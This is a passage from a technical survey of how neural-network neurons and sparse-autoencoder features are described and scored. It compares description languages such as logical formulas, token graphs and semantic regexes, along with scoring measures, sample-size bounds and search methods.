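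The average IoU also rose, from 0.05 for single concepts and 0.08 for ordinary formulas to 0.15 across the five ranges. This is partly because the weakest range scored 0.27, with formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", while the strongest scored only 0.09. La Rosa and colleagues got the same sort of formula from untrained networks. Common colours overlap with a wide range of activations by chance. If a unit fires at random on 30 per cent of pixels and a label covers 60 per cent, the expected overlap is 18 per cent of pixels and the union is 72 per cent, which gives an IoU of 0.25. La Rosa and colleagues classed 93 per cent of the weakest ranges as unspecialized, so widening the language to cover weak activations partly showed that there was little there to describe.

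### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng drop the cut-off altogether. Their descriptions are weighted sums such as

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …

where each concept stands for the probability that it is present in the image. These probabilities can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text matches an image. With SigLIP, the vocabulary includes Broden's labels, the names of the image classes and 6,800 English nouns. A regression that penalizes large weights picks out promising concepts. A second step then adds them one at a time, stopping at ten or when another concept barely helps. The nouns alone allow about 6 × 10³¹ sets of ten, before a filter removes those that don't appear in the images, and the weights can be any real numbers.

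On the image network ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.38, against 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.19 for the best of the earlier methods tested. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because they aimed only at the strongest activations, while the comparison covers all images. The vocabulary probably mattered too, since weighted sums restricted to the dataset's own labels reached 0.29. Oikarinen and Weng then replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and scored the effect on the network's output, with 0 for a constant prediction and 1 for a perfect one. Their descriptions scored 0.07, more than three times as high as the earlier methods, but this still leaves most of what the neurons do undescribed.

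Unlike a formula, a sum can express degrees, but it can't express AND. In the example with sixteen inputs, the unit fires only on colour words in political text. The weights that minimize the squared error are ⅓ for "colour word" and ⅓ for "political text". They predict an activation of ⅔ on the four inputs where the unit fires and ⅓ on eight inputs where it doesn't. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is still 0.82, so a researcher who saw only the score might well accept the description. Applying a cut-off to the sum would fix the problem, but the description would then no longer express degrees.

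### Token graphs

Text allows a more literal kind of description. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, describe a neuron by the exact tokens (words or fragments of words) that set it off and the earlier tokens that have to come first. Their program works through the following steps:

1. It takes texts that activate the neuron strongly and finds the token with the highest activation in each.
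2. It cuts away earlier text for as long as at least half of that activation survives.
3. It blanks out the remaining tokens one at a time to see which of them matter.
4. It asks a small language model for likely substitutes for the important tokens, and keeps those that still activate the neuron.
5. It merges the results into a branching structure in which each path ends at a token where the neuron should fire.

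One neuron's graph requires the tokens of "category: reptiles" followed by "idae", as in Gekkonidae, the scientific name for a family of geckos. A description is any set of paths, and with a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are over 10¹⁴ possible paths with one activating token and two positions before it.

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in the MLPs of a six-layer language model and tested each graph on more texts that strongly activated its neuron. The average F1 score, which is high only if a graph predicts most of the real firings and most of its predictions are right, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. They explain that later neurons respond to more abstract concepts, which many different tokens can express, and that ten texts per neuron are too few to cover them. The drop therefore reflects both approximation error and estimation error.

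Another neuron shows a limit of the language more clearly. It fires on almost any token in a sequence that has occurred before, as in "ab…ab". The rule is short in English, but a token graph cannot express the requirement that one token be the same as another. It can only list the repetitions in the sample. Foote and colleagues found the neuron by searching for graphs with the same token in both roles, and supplied the general rule themselves.

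The graph shown to people also differs from the one used to compute the F1 scores. The scored graph keeps a placeholder for each unimportant token, so it specifies how far apart the important tokens must be. The displayed graph omits the placeholders and therefore describes a looser condition.

### Decision rules

A researcher who already knows roughly what a network computes can design a description language for that one task. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on a logic puzzle. Each input is a list of ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, such as "x₀ is true or x₁ is false", and the network must decide whether some assignment of values meets all ten. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so every puzzle has 32 yes-or-no properties, one for whether each assignment solves it. Nearly all of the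 network's decision passes through 34 neurons, and Palumbo and colleagues explain each neuron as a rule about these properties.

One study compared two languages for describing neurons in terms of 32 yes-or-no properties of a puzzle. The simpler language combines properties only with OR, as in "fires if assignment 3, 7 or 20 solves the puzzle", and contains 2³² (about four billion) rules. The richer one uses decision trees, which can represent any yes-or-no function of the properties. The number of such functions has more than a billion digits. Neither language can describe a neuron that reacts to the order in which the puzzle lists its conditions, because none of the properties depends on that order.

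The decision trees described the 34 neurons more accurately, getting their state wrong on at most about 18 per cent of puzzles, compared with 31 per cent for the OR rules. But when Palumbo and colleagues replaced the neurons with these descriptions, the decision trees changed the network's final answer on about 1.3 per cent of puzzles, and the OR rules on only 0.3 per cent.

A likely reason is that an OR rule can never fire on an unsolvable puzzle. If the rules together cover all 32 assignments, they always give the right answer, and the network is right 99.76 per cent of the time. The simple rules would then match the network's output by solving the puzzle, even where they misdescribe how individual neurons contribute. The dark matter formula had a similar drawback.

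### Semantic regexes

Programmers use regular expressions, or regexes, to specify patterns of characters. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, adapted the idea to patterns of meaning. Their language has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches members of the category, such as "red" and "blue".

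Modifiers combine these elements. Two elements written side by side must match one after the other, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. A context modifier restricts a pattern to a topic, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "Green Party" but not "green apple". This exactly describes the unit that fires on colour words in political text. Boggust and colleagues developed the language by looking through thousands of features in several models and adding elements until they could describe all of the features.

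The language has no fixed size, because a field or a context can contain any English phrase. It has no symbol for NOT, although a phrase such as "colours other than blue" could express negation. A description specifies only whether a text matches, not how strongly the feature responds. The language can easily describe simple polysemantic features, but heavily mixed ones produce long lists of unrelated symbols that nobody could understand.

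#### Accuracy

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two ways of getting English descriptions. One follows Bills and colleagues and shows the explainer each token with its activation. The other shows ordinary text with the activating words marked. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote all the descriptions and also graded them. The comparison used 100 SAE features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, with two sizes of SAE for the latter. These are the average scores for GPT-2 Small:

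| Test | English (activations shown) | English (words marked) | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

To measure clarity, the grader writes new texts from the description, and the researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. Detection, responsiveness and purity measure how well the grader can use the description to tell activating texts from random ones, and fuzzing does the same for individual words. Faithfulness tests whether the description fits what the model writes when researchers strengthen the feature.

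Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as English. Their evidence is strongest for clarity, where a statistical test showed that the regexes were at most 5 per cent worse on all three sets of features. They report the same result for detection on one set and responsiveness on another, so it holds for five of the eighteen combinations of measure and feature set. On purity and faithfulness, the regexes scored 0.11 to 0.19 lower than the better English method on every set. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the language, because the explainer saw ten example texts when writing a regex and twenty when using the better English method.

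#### What equal scores mean when one model does both jobs

A score in this pipeline depends on what the language can express, which descriptions the explainer finds and how well the grader interprets them. If GPT-4o-mini is too weak to find the best description in either language, the two languages could score the same even if they differ in what they can express. Boggust and colleagues checked this by using the larger GPT-4o for both explaining and grading on 520 features, and concluded that the choice of model does not affect the comparison.

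When GPT-4o replaced the small model, the simpler English method's responsiveness rose from 0.83 to 0.90 and its purity from 0.73 to 0.84. The regexes stayed at 0.84 for responsiveness and rose from 0.68 to 0.74 for purity. English had been about level with the regexes on responsiveness and was now clearly ahead. The small model had evidently been limiting the English method. Because GPT-4o took over both writing and reading the English descriptions, the experiment can't show whether it wrote better English or was better at reading it.

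Oikarinen and Weng raise a different objection to using one model for both jobs, which is that a misunderstanding shared by explainer and grader can raise the score. For example, Boggust and colleagues use the regex `[:field musician:]` to describe a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift. A person would expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" too, but a grader that read the field as a list of names would mark the description as correct. However, GPT-4o-mini had only a short introduction to the regex language and sometimes misread it, which would lower the regexes' scores. The equal scores show that this model can do about as much with semantic regexes as with English on some tests, but not that the two languages can express the same things.

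#### Length, consistency and human readers

The regexes are shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for English from marked text and 55 for English from activations. They are also more consistent. When the explainer described the same GPT-2 feature from different samples of activating text, it produced identical regexes 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for English from activations and zero for English from marked text. This test measures agreement in wording more than in meaning, since it counts "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" as different. Consistent wording is still useful to someone searching thousands of descriptions for duplicates.

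A fixed grammar also makes complexity countable. Across 1,000 features per layer, later layers needed regexes with more elements, and more abstract elements. This result, from a language that can express abstract categories, agrees with the falling scores of token graphs.

Boggust and colleagues tested whether people understand the regexes by giving 24 AI experts descriptions of GPT-2 features. For each description, the participants wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the gap in activation between the best of the three phrases and the near miss. Regexes did as well as or better than English on 9 of the 12 features, but English did clearly better on two. One of those two features responds to days of the week, but only weakly to a day on its own. People given the regex wrote just "Monday", while people given the description "days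 of the week indicating specific events" wrote whole sentences, which activated the feature more.

The study is small. Boggust and colleagues chose features that had accurate descriptions in both languages, so the study shows how people read good regexes but doesn't measure how often one exists.

### Free English

A method that uses English doesn't need to define a grammar, and its descriptions are typically a phrase or a sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word strings, though most of them are nonsense. English can also restate anything in the other languages, including formulas, weights and lists of tokens. With no limit on length, its approximation error would be zero, because a description could list all of the network's weights and so predict every activation, although it wouldn't explain anything.

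The practical limit is therefore what a short text can convey. A short phrase can't list a unit's twenty unrelated triggers, and it can't easily convey that a snowmobile counts for more than a sled. It also leaves much to the reader's interpretation. In the user study, one feature fired on times followed by "p.m.". The English description mentioned the "p.m." format, but a participant took it to mean any time in the evening and left the letters out. Everyone who saw the regex included the letters. Another feature fired on forms of "expected to". Its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, and a participant wrongly assumed that the feature wouldn't fire without anticipation.

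Unlike a formula, which makes the same predictions whoever applies it, an English sentence makes predictions only once a person or a model has interpreted it, so two readers can give the same sentence different scores. A low score may therefore be due to a poor interpretation rather than to the language, the search, the data or the unit.

### More operators, shorter formulas

A richer language can give a worse result, as Rosenberg's decision trees showed, and the computation needed to search it can be enough to cause this. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) generates every formula up to a given number of nodes and fits them all, so the search misses nothing within that limit. With n symbols, there are nᵏ ways to fill k nodes. Most of these are invalid or duplicates, but the number of remaining formulas still grows exponentially with k.

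Desmond (2026), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, counted the distinct formulas in one variable for several sets of symbols. A basic set of eight symbols, with arithmetic, powers and reciprocals, gives 77,053 formulas of up to ten nodes. Adding square, square root, exponential and logarithm gives 222,838 formulas of up to eight nodes and 1,454,666 of up to nine. The enumeration with the larger set stopped at nine nodes, where removing duplicates had taken several days on dozens of processor cores. The larger set therefore lets the search use logarithms but leaves out formulas with ten nodes.

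Adding an operator can also make a formula short enough for a search to find. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) uses k log n nats to state a formula with k nodes, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. Suppose there are ten symbols (n = 10), including sine, cosine and division. The tangent of x is then sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and takes 5 log 10 = 11.5 nats. Adding the tangent as an eleventh symbol cuts this to two nodes and 4.8 nats. A ten-node formula that doesn't use the tangent goes from 23 nats to 24. But there are now 2.6 times as many ways to fill ten nodes, and an exhaustive search has to cover them whether or not the tangent turns out to be useful.

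The same arithmetic applies to concepts. Suppose that a researcher can afford to score a billion logical formulas for each unit. La Rosa and Gilpin's count, again with three connectives, shows how long the formulas can be before the budget runs out:

| Concepts in the list | Longest formulas covered in full | Formulas up to that length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 concepts | 154 million |
| 100 | 3 concepts | 8.8 million |
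| 1,105 | 2 concepts | 3.7 million |

If the right description joins three concepts from the list of 100, a full search of that list will find it. A search of the larger list will stop at two concepts and return something worse, even though the larger language contains the right description. Moving to the larger list keeps approximation error the same or lowers it, but raises optimization error by more. If the larger list includes a single word for the right description, the result is reversed.

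Beam search and language-model explainers can reach longer descriptions because they don't try every candidate, but they aren't guaranteed to find the best one. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023), which applies exhaustive search to theories of the early universe, treats the choice of operators as a prior assumption and recommends comparing results from several sets of operators. For units, comparing languages in this way can also reveal a failed search, because the best description in a larger language can't score lower on the same probing set than the best one in a smaller language it contains. If the larger language returns a lower score, the search missed its best description.

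## Scoring explanations on a limited set of inputs

Comparisons between description languages depend on how the descriptions are scored, and some scores favor descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. In 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gave the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "the bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

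### Too broad and too narrow

*Recall* is the share of a unit's firing inputs that the description covers, and *precision* is the share of the described inputs on which the unit fires. The broad description of the "stop" feature has perfect recall, and the narrow one has perfect precision. The F1 score combines the two and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (IoU + 1).

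Human ratings often measure only recall. Bau and colleagues' raters, for example, judged only the image patches that activated a unit most.

Another common score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. In one version, the positive cases are inputs that activate the unit, and inputs are ranked by how well the description fits them. In the other, the positive cases are inputs that fit the description, and inputs are ranked by how strongly they activate the unit.

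Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs. A narrow description covers 50 of the 100 and nothing else, while a broad one covers all 100 and another 100 besides. An exact description would get 1 on every row of this table, which treats activations as simply on or off:

| Score | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.990 |
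| AUROC, firing against non-firing inputs | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| AUROC, described against other inputs | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy barely falls in either case, because it mostly reflects the thousands of inputs that neither activate the unit nor fit the description. The first AUROC barely falls for the broad description, because the 100 extra inputs are only about 1 per cent of those that don't activate the unit.

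### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this comparison into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. The *missing labels* test randomly deletes half of the labels for a unit's correct concept. The *extra labels* test adds random labels until their number doubles. A score passes if it falls noticeably on more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, for real units and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

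Only five scores passed both tests: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which averages precision over different levels of recall. Recall, the first version of AUROC and *balanced accuracy* (the average of accuracy on firing inputs and accuracy on non-firing inputs) failed the extra labels test, so they don't sufficiently penalize descriptions that are too broad. Precision and the second version of AUROC failed the missing labels test, so they don't sufficiently penalize descriptions that are too narrow. Ordinary accuracy failed both tests.

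Most of the failures involve units that rarely fire. When a unit fires on more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall detects the extra labels. If γ is the share of inputs on which the unit fires, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by γ ÷ (2(1 − γ)). For a unit that fires on one input in a thousand, the drop is 0.0005. SAE features are designed to fire rarely, so this is the usual case for them.

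Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image network, replacing the random labels with broader and narrower concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. Random labels may not imitate well a concept that is really too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that detects dogs. The same five scores passed.

They also measured how well each score separates right from wrong descriptions when the correct description is known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 averaged 0.81, and rank correlation averaged only 0.09. Most of these units were final-layer neurons trained to detect a particular class, and hidden neurons may behave differently. Cosine similarity also did well, but it performed far worse when the researchers added 1 to every activation, which the next layer could easily cancel. They recommend correlation instead.

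### Simulation and the audit of GPT-4's explanations

The simulation score that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2's neurons is a correlation calculated on ten excerpts per neuron, the five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation fails the extra labels test with this kind of sampling, because only recall matters on half the inputs. Researchers can still include extra high-activation inputs if they weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

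*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000". The description "years 2000 and 2001" is wrong for one of the two years it covers, but the error affects the score only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If "2001" appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the chance that any of the five contains it is about 0.5 per cent.

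To see how much this mattered in practice, they audited 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted GPT-4's explanation, and they put these into sentences to see whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

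These were among the best explanations in the release. The sampling explains how descriptions with low precision could score so well, but not why their recall was low. Recall was probably low because Huang and colleagues counted any positive activation as firing, while GPT-4 had seen only the texts that activated each neuron most.

Their second test measured how neurons affect the model's output. Suppose a model reads "The year after 2023 is" while researchers replace the activations of certain neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests on unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Choosing neurons whose GPT-4 explanations mentioned the relevant concept worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, except on numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing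 neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better than either method.

This is weaker evidence against individual explanations than it may appear. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, so part of the failure comes from treating the neuron as the unit of analysis. An explanation can also correctly describe what activates a neuron without predicting how the neuron affects the output.

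Researchers have since developed scores for explanations of a feature's effects. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues strengthen a feature while a model writes, then measure how much easier the explanation is to guess from the new text. Features that scored poorly on explanations of what activates them tended to score slightly better on this test. One feature made the model write words about reputation, although no simple description covered the inputs that activated it. Features like this score poorly on inputs because the explanations are only allowed to describe inputs.

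### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Paulo and colleagues also introduced detection and fuzzing as alternatives to simulation. In detection, a language model judges which whole excerpts should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in an excerpt are the ones that should activate it. Both methods cost less than a fifth as much as simulation for the same number of excerpts. Boggust and colleagues later used them to compare semantic regexes with English.

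Different scoring methods can give the same description very different scores. One description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word, but almost any sentence contains such a verb. Another, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to work out which part of the address activates the feature. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

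#### Random negatives are too easy

Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. Accuracy on an evenly split sample is the same as balanced accuracy, so a description that is too broad can still score well. Most features fire on less than 0.1 per cent of the text. If a feature fires on 0.1 per cent of excerpts and its description covers twice as many, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 100 random excerpts fits the description, and the test then misses the error.

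One remedy is to use harder negatives, such as excerpts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports detection scores with up to 50 of these and, separately, with 50 random negatives. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, which reduces the risk that a shared misreading raises the score. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), by contrast, judges each description on four active and four inactive excerpts. Averaging over 1,000 features makes its comparison between SAEs fairly steady, but four inactive excerpts are rarely enough to show that a particular description is too broad.

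Detection also can't show whether a description fits its own feature better than it fits a similar one. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that people had labelled and found that 101 had the label "plural nouns". Notes on these features record differences that the label omits, such as firing in algebra or scientific contexts. McCann proposes testing whether a description can be used to distinguish texts that activate only its own feature from texts that activate only a close neighbor. A label that fits both equally well would score 0.5. McCann hasn't yet run this test. A shared label is a fault only if the features fire on different texts.

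#### New inputs

Boggust and colleagues' clarity score takes a third approach, testing the unit on texts that a language model writes from the description. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that researchers have used this approach for both neurons and SAE features. Its bias is the opposite of detection's, because it favors descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Given the description "the word 'stop'", the model might write about a bus stop, which wouldn't activate the feature. But if the description were "'stop' after 'don't'", every generated text would activate the feature, and the test wouldn't reveal that the description omits "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated texts, to measure precision, with existing texts, to measure recall, as Huang and colleagues had done to calculate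 F1.

#### Scoring without the explanation

The way researchers construct a test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. In most of the activating excerpts, Neuronpedia had trimmed the text so that the strongest activation fell on the middle word. The rule "answer yes if the middle word is marked" had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Neuronpedia hadn't kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on this reconstruction, and it reached 0.969.

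There is little sign that the language models used this shortcut, since they rarely followed the rule on the few excerpts where it gave the wrong answer. But 0.838 is still hard to interpret, because a higher score is possible without any explanation. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best rule that ignores explanations next to every result, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. On excerpts cut at random positions, a small open simulator scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the explanations did carry information.

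### How many inputs a search needs

Even a score that passes both sanity checks is only an estimate when it comes from a sample. Yan and colleagues use their analogy between explaining a neuron and machine learning to limit how wrong the estimate can be. For a single concept chosen in advance, let r(δ) be a margin that the error exceeds with probability at most δ. For accuracy on n independent inputs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

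r(δ) = √(log(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

With 10,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.014.

A search picks its concept from a set C after seeing the scores, so the winner may have come first because of a lucky sample. Yan and colleagues therefore divide the allowed error probability δ equally among the concepts and use the margin r(δ/|C|), where |C| is the number of concepts. The chance that any estimate is off by more than this margin is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, all the estimates are within the margin at the same time with 95 per cent confidence.

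It follows that the winner is nearly as good as the best concept:

1. The best concept's score on the probing set is at most r below its true score.
2. The winner scored at least as high on the probing set.
3. The winner's true score is at most r below its score on the probing set.

The winner's true score is therefore at most 2r below the best concept's. In terms of the three errors, 2r is a ceiling on estimation error. For accuracy with 10,000 inputs, it works out as follows:

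| Description language | Number of descriptions | 2r |
|---|---|---|
| Single concepts from Broden | 1,198 | 0.046 |
| Formulas of three concepts | about 15 billion | 0.074 |
| Ten-word strings of English | 10⁴⁰ | 0.14 |

The second row allows three connectives in each of two places, which gives 1,198³ × 9 formulas. This makes the language about 13 million times larger, but 2r rises by only 60 per cent because it depends on the logarithm of the language's size. About 25,000 inputs would bring 2r back to 0.046. The third row assumes that whoever reads a description always interprets it the same way.

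The 2r guarantee holds only if the search finds the highest-scoring description. Beam search may miss it, but the margin r covers every description in the language, so the measured score of whatever beam search returns is still within r of its true score. The inputs also have to be independent. Ten thousand words from a hundred documents don't count as ten thousand independent inputs, because neighboring words tend to be about the same thing.

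#### Why IoU needs more data

The guarantee is often useless when explanations are scored by accuracy, because the explanation "never fires" already scores within 0.046 of perfect for a unit that fires on 1 per cent of inputs.

IoU doesn't have this weakness, but it uses far less of the sample. It equals accuracy measured only on inputs where the unit fires or the description holds. Yan and colleagues therefore use the same formula, but replace n with the number of those inputs. They do something similar for other scores:

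| Score | Effective sample |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | all n inputs |
| Recall | inputs on which the unit fires |
| Precision | inputs that fit the description |
| IoU | inputs on which either is true |
| AUROC, described against other inputs | n × ρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share that fit the description |

(Their paper uses the names "recall" and "precision" the other way round.)

If a unit fires on 100 of 10,000 inputs, an exact description has an effective sample of 100. The margin 2r is then ten times as large for IoU as for accuracy, at 0.46 for single concepts and 0.74 for three-concept formulas. Reducing the single-concept margin to 0.046 would take a million inputs. Since real image neurons often have a best IoU below 0.1, a margin of 0.46 gives no useful guarantee for them. The bound describes the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

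Yan and colleagues checked the rates by simulation. They repeatedly sampled inputs for a unit that fires on 5 per cent of them. For each score, they recorded the error bound that held in 95 per cent of trials. Accuracy had the smallest error throughout. When the concept was present in 5 per cent of inputs, AUROC had the next smallest. When it was present in only one input in a thousand, AUROC and precision became much less reliable than IoU and recall, because 10,000 inputs contain only about ten examples of the concept. IoU remained more reliable because the unit still fired on about 500 inputs, more than a typical SAE feature would.

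In a second simulation, a search chose among 1,000 concepts. The gap between its choice and the best concept shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, as the theory predicts. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many inputs.

### Sets of possible explanations

When the sample is too small to identify one concept, a method can return several. Yan and colleagues create 100 new probing sets by drawing inputs from the original with replacement, a technique called *bootstrapping*. They run the search on each set and count how often it returns each concept. Starting with the most frequent, they add concepts to a list until the list accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

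They prove a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right concept, assuming that the concept is in the language and has the fixed lead mentioned earlier, here called Δ, over every other concept. A concept left out of the set can have won at most five runs, which is very unlikely for the right concept if each run has a high chance of finding it.

That chance depends heavily on Δ. For accuracy with 10,000 inputs and 1,198 concepts, the probability that a run picks a wrong concept is at most 0.9 per cent when Δ is 0.05. When Δ is 0.03, the formula gives a limit above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

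The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same original inputs. If the probing set is misleading, the runs are likely to be wrong together. In the chest X-ray example, resampling the same images could never separate lung opacity from the hospital's markings. Agreement between runs therefore shows that an explanation is stable, but a stable explanation can still be wrong.

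Bootstrapping is a useful way to measure stability and takes little extra time. For one explanation method, 100 bootstrap runs added about 30 per cent to the running time. With Network Dissection, the most frequent concept for a neuron in ResNet-50 was the top label in 79 per cent of runs on average. The average was 91 per cent for a second image network, ViT-B/16, but 28 per cent for a third, ConvNeXt-Base, where it took seven concepts on average to account for 90 per cent of the runs. A researcher who saw only the top label for each neuron would not know that the labels for ConvNeXt-Base were so unstable.

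### Stronger searches exploit flawed scores

More data reduces estimation error, but it doesn't correct a biased score. If researchers maximize recall, testing on a million inputs only makes them more certain to choose an overly broad description. Approximation, estimation and optimization error are all shortfalls in the chosen score, so a description can have none of them and still be bad if the score is biased.

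A weak search gives some accidental protection against overly broad descriptions. When researchers ask a language model for a single description, its breadth depends mostly on the model's writing habits and the examples provided, whereas a search that keeps the highest scorer among hundreds of candidates makes breadth depend on the score. With random negatives, detection usually gives "the word 'stop'" the same score as the exact description. If the grader overlooks a single "won't stop" while applying the more complicated exact description, the search keeps the broad one.

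McCann argues on similar grounds, but without an experiment, that selecting explanations by their detection scores will favor generic ones. Chen provides some evidence from tests of scoring models. A small model trained to score Neuronpedia's excerpts lost 63 per cent of its score on excerpts cut at random positions. A second model of the same kind, trained without explanations, reached 83 per cent of the first model's score on the original type of excerpt. The small models had evidently learned to use the shortcuts that the larger language models mostly did not use.

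A search that tries more descriptions is also more likely to find one that scores well by chance. On 200 excerpts, the accuracy of one description chosen in advance is within 0.10 of its true value with 95 per cent confidence, but for the best of 1,000 descriptions the margin is 0.16. Testing the best description on fresh excerpts corrects for this, and Oikarinen and colleagues advise always keeping the excerpts used for searching and testing separate. But if the fresh excerpts contain the same easy negatives, the bias towards broad descriptions will remain.

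This matters more as researchers optimize the scores directly. Paulo and colleagues suggest using the scores to train explainers, and agent systems already use them to revise their descriptions. When a stronger search raises a detection score, a test with the opposite bias, such as generating new texts, can help show whether the description has improved or only become broader. A penalty for complexity wouldn't solve the problem, since "the word 'stop'" is also shorter than the correct description.

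## Searching a language of formulas

Network Dissection scores every label on its list, so it always finds the best one. Labels can combine into far too many formulas to score them all, so a program has to choose which ones to score. Usually nobody knows the best formula, which makes it hard to tell how far the search's result falls short of it. But for short logical formulas about image neurons and for short equations, researchers have computed the best answer and compared it with what ordinary searches return.

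### Beam search

A list of 1,105 concepts gives 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts. To score each one, the program has to compare it with the neuron at every pixel of every image in the probing set. In a test by La Rosa and Gilpin with 1,198 concepts, scoring about 54,000 formulas for one neuron took 5,929 seconds on average, or 0.11 seconds per formula. At that speed, scoring all 15 billion formulas of up to three of those concepts would take more than 50 years per neuron.

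Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search with a width of 10. Their program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept and every connective, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until it reaches the maximum length. Each round scores roughly 33,000 formulas, so building formulas of ten concepts means scoring about 300,000.

The example with sixteen inputs shows what can go wrong. The unit fires on inputs 1 to 4, and "colour word AND political text" describes it exactly. A beam of width 1 starts by keeping "the word 'party'", which scores 0.6, while the other two concepts score 0.5. It then has six ways to extend "party":

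| Formula | Holds on | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| party AND political text | 1–3 | 0.75 |
| party AND colour word | 1–3, 5 | 0.6 |
| party OR colour word | 1–8 | 0.5 |
| party OR political text | 1–5, 9–12 | 0.44 |
| party AND NOT colour word | nothing | 0 |
| party AND NOT political text | 5 | 0 |

The search keeps "party AND political text". Adding "colour word" with AND changes nothing, and adding it with OR or AND NOT lowers the score, so the search ends at 0.75. A beam of width 2 also keeps one of the two concepts that scored 0.5. Whichever it keeps, the next round joins it to the other and finds the exact rule.

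The search could still have succeeded from "party", because "(party OR colour word) AND political text" also holds on exactly inputs 1 to 4. But it would have had to keep "party OR colour word", which scores only 0.5. Beam search can miss a good formula whenever the partial formulas leading to it score badly. A wider beam makes this less likely but can't rule it out unless it keeps every partial formula.

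### A search with a guarantee

La Rosa and Gilpin developed a method that is certain to find the best formula while scoring very few formulas. It calculates the highest and lowest IoU that each partial formula could lead to, and discards the partial formulas that can't lead to the best one.

The method builds formulas one concept at a time, under the same restrictions as earlier searches. It also assumes that no connective makes a formula true where both of its parts are false. OR, AND and AND NOT meet this condition, but "if … then" would not.

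#### Unique and shared locations

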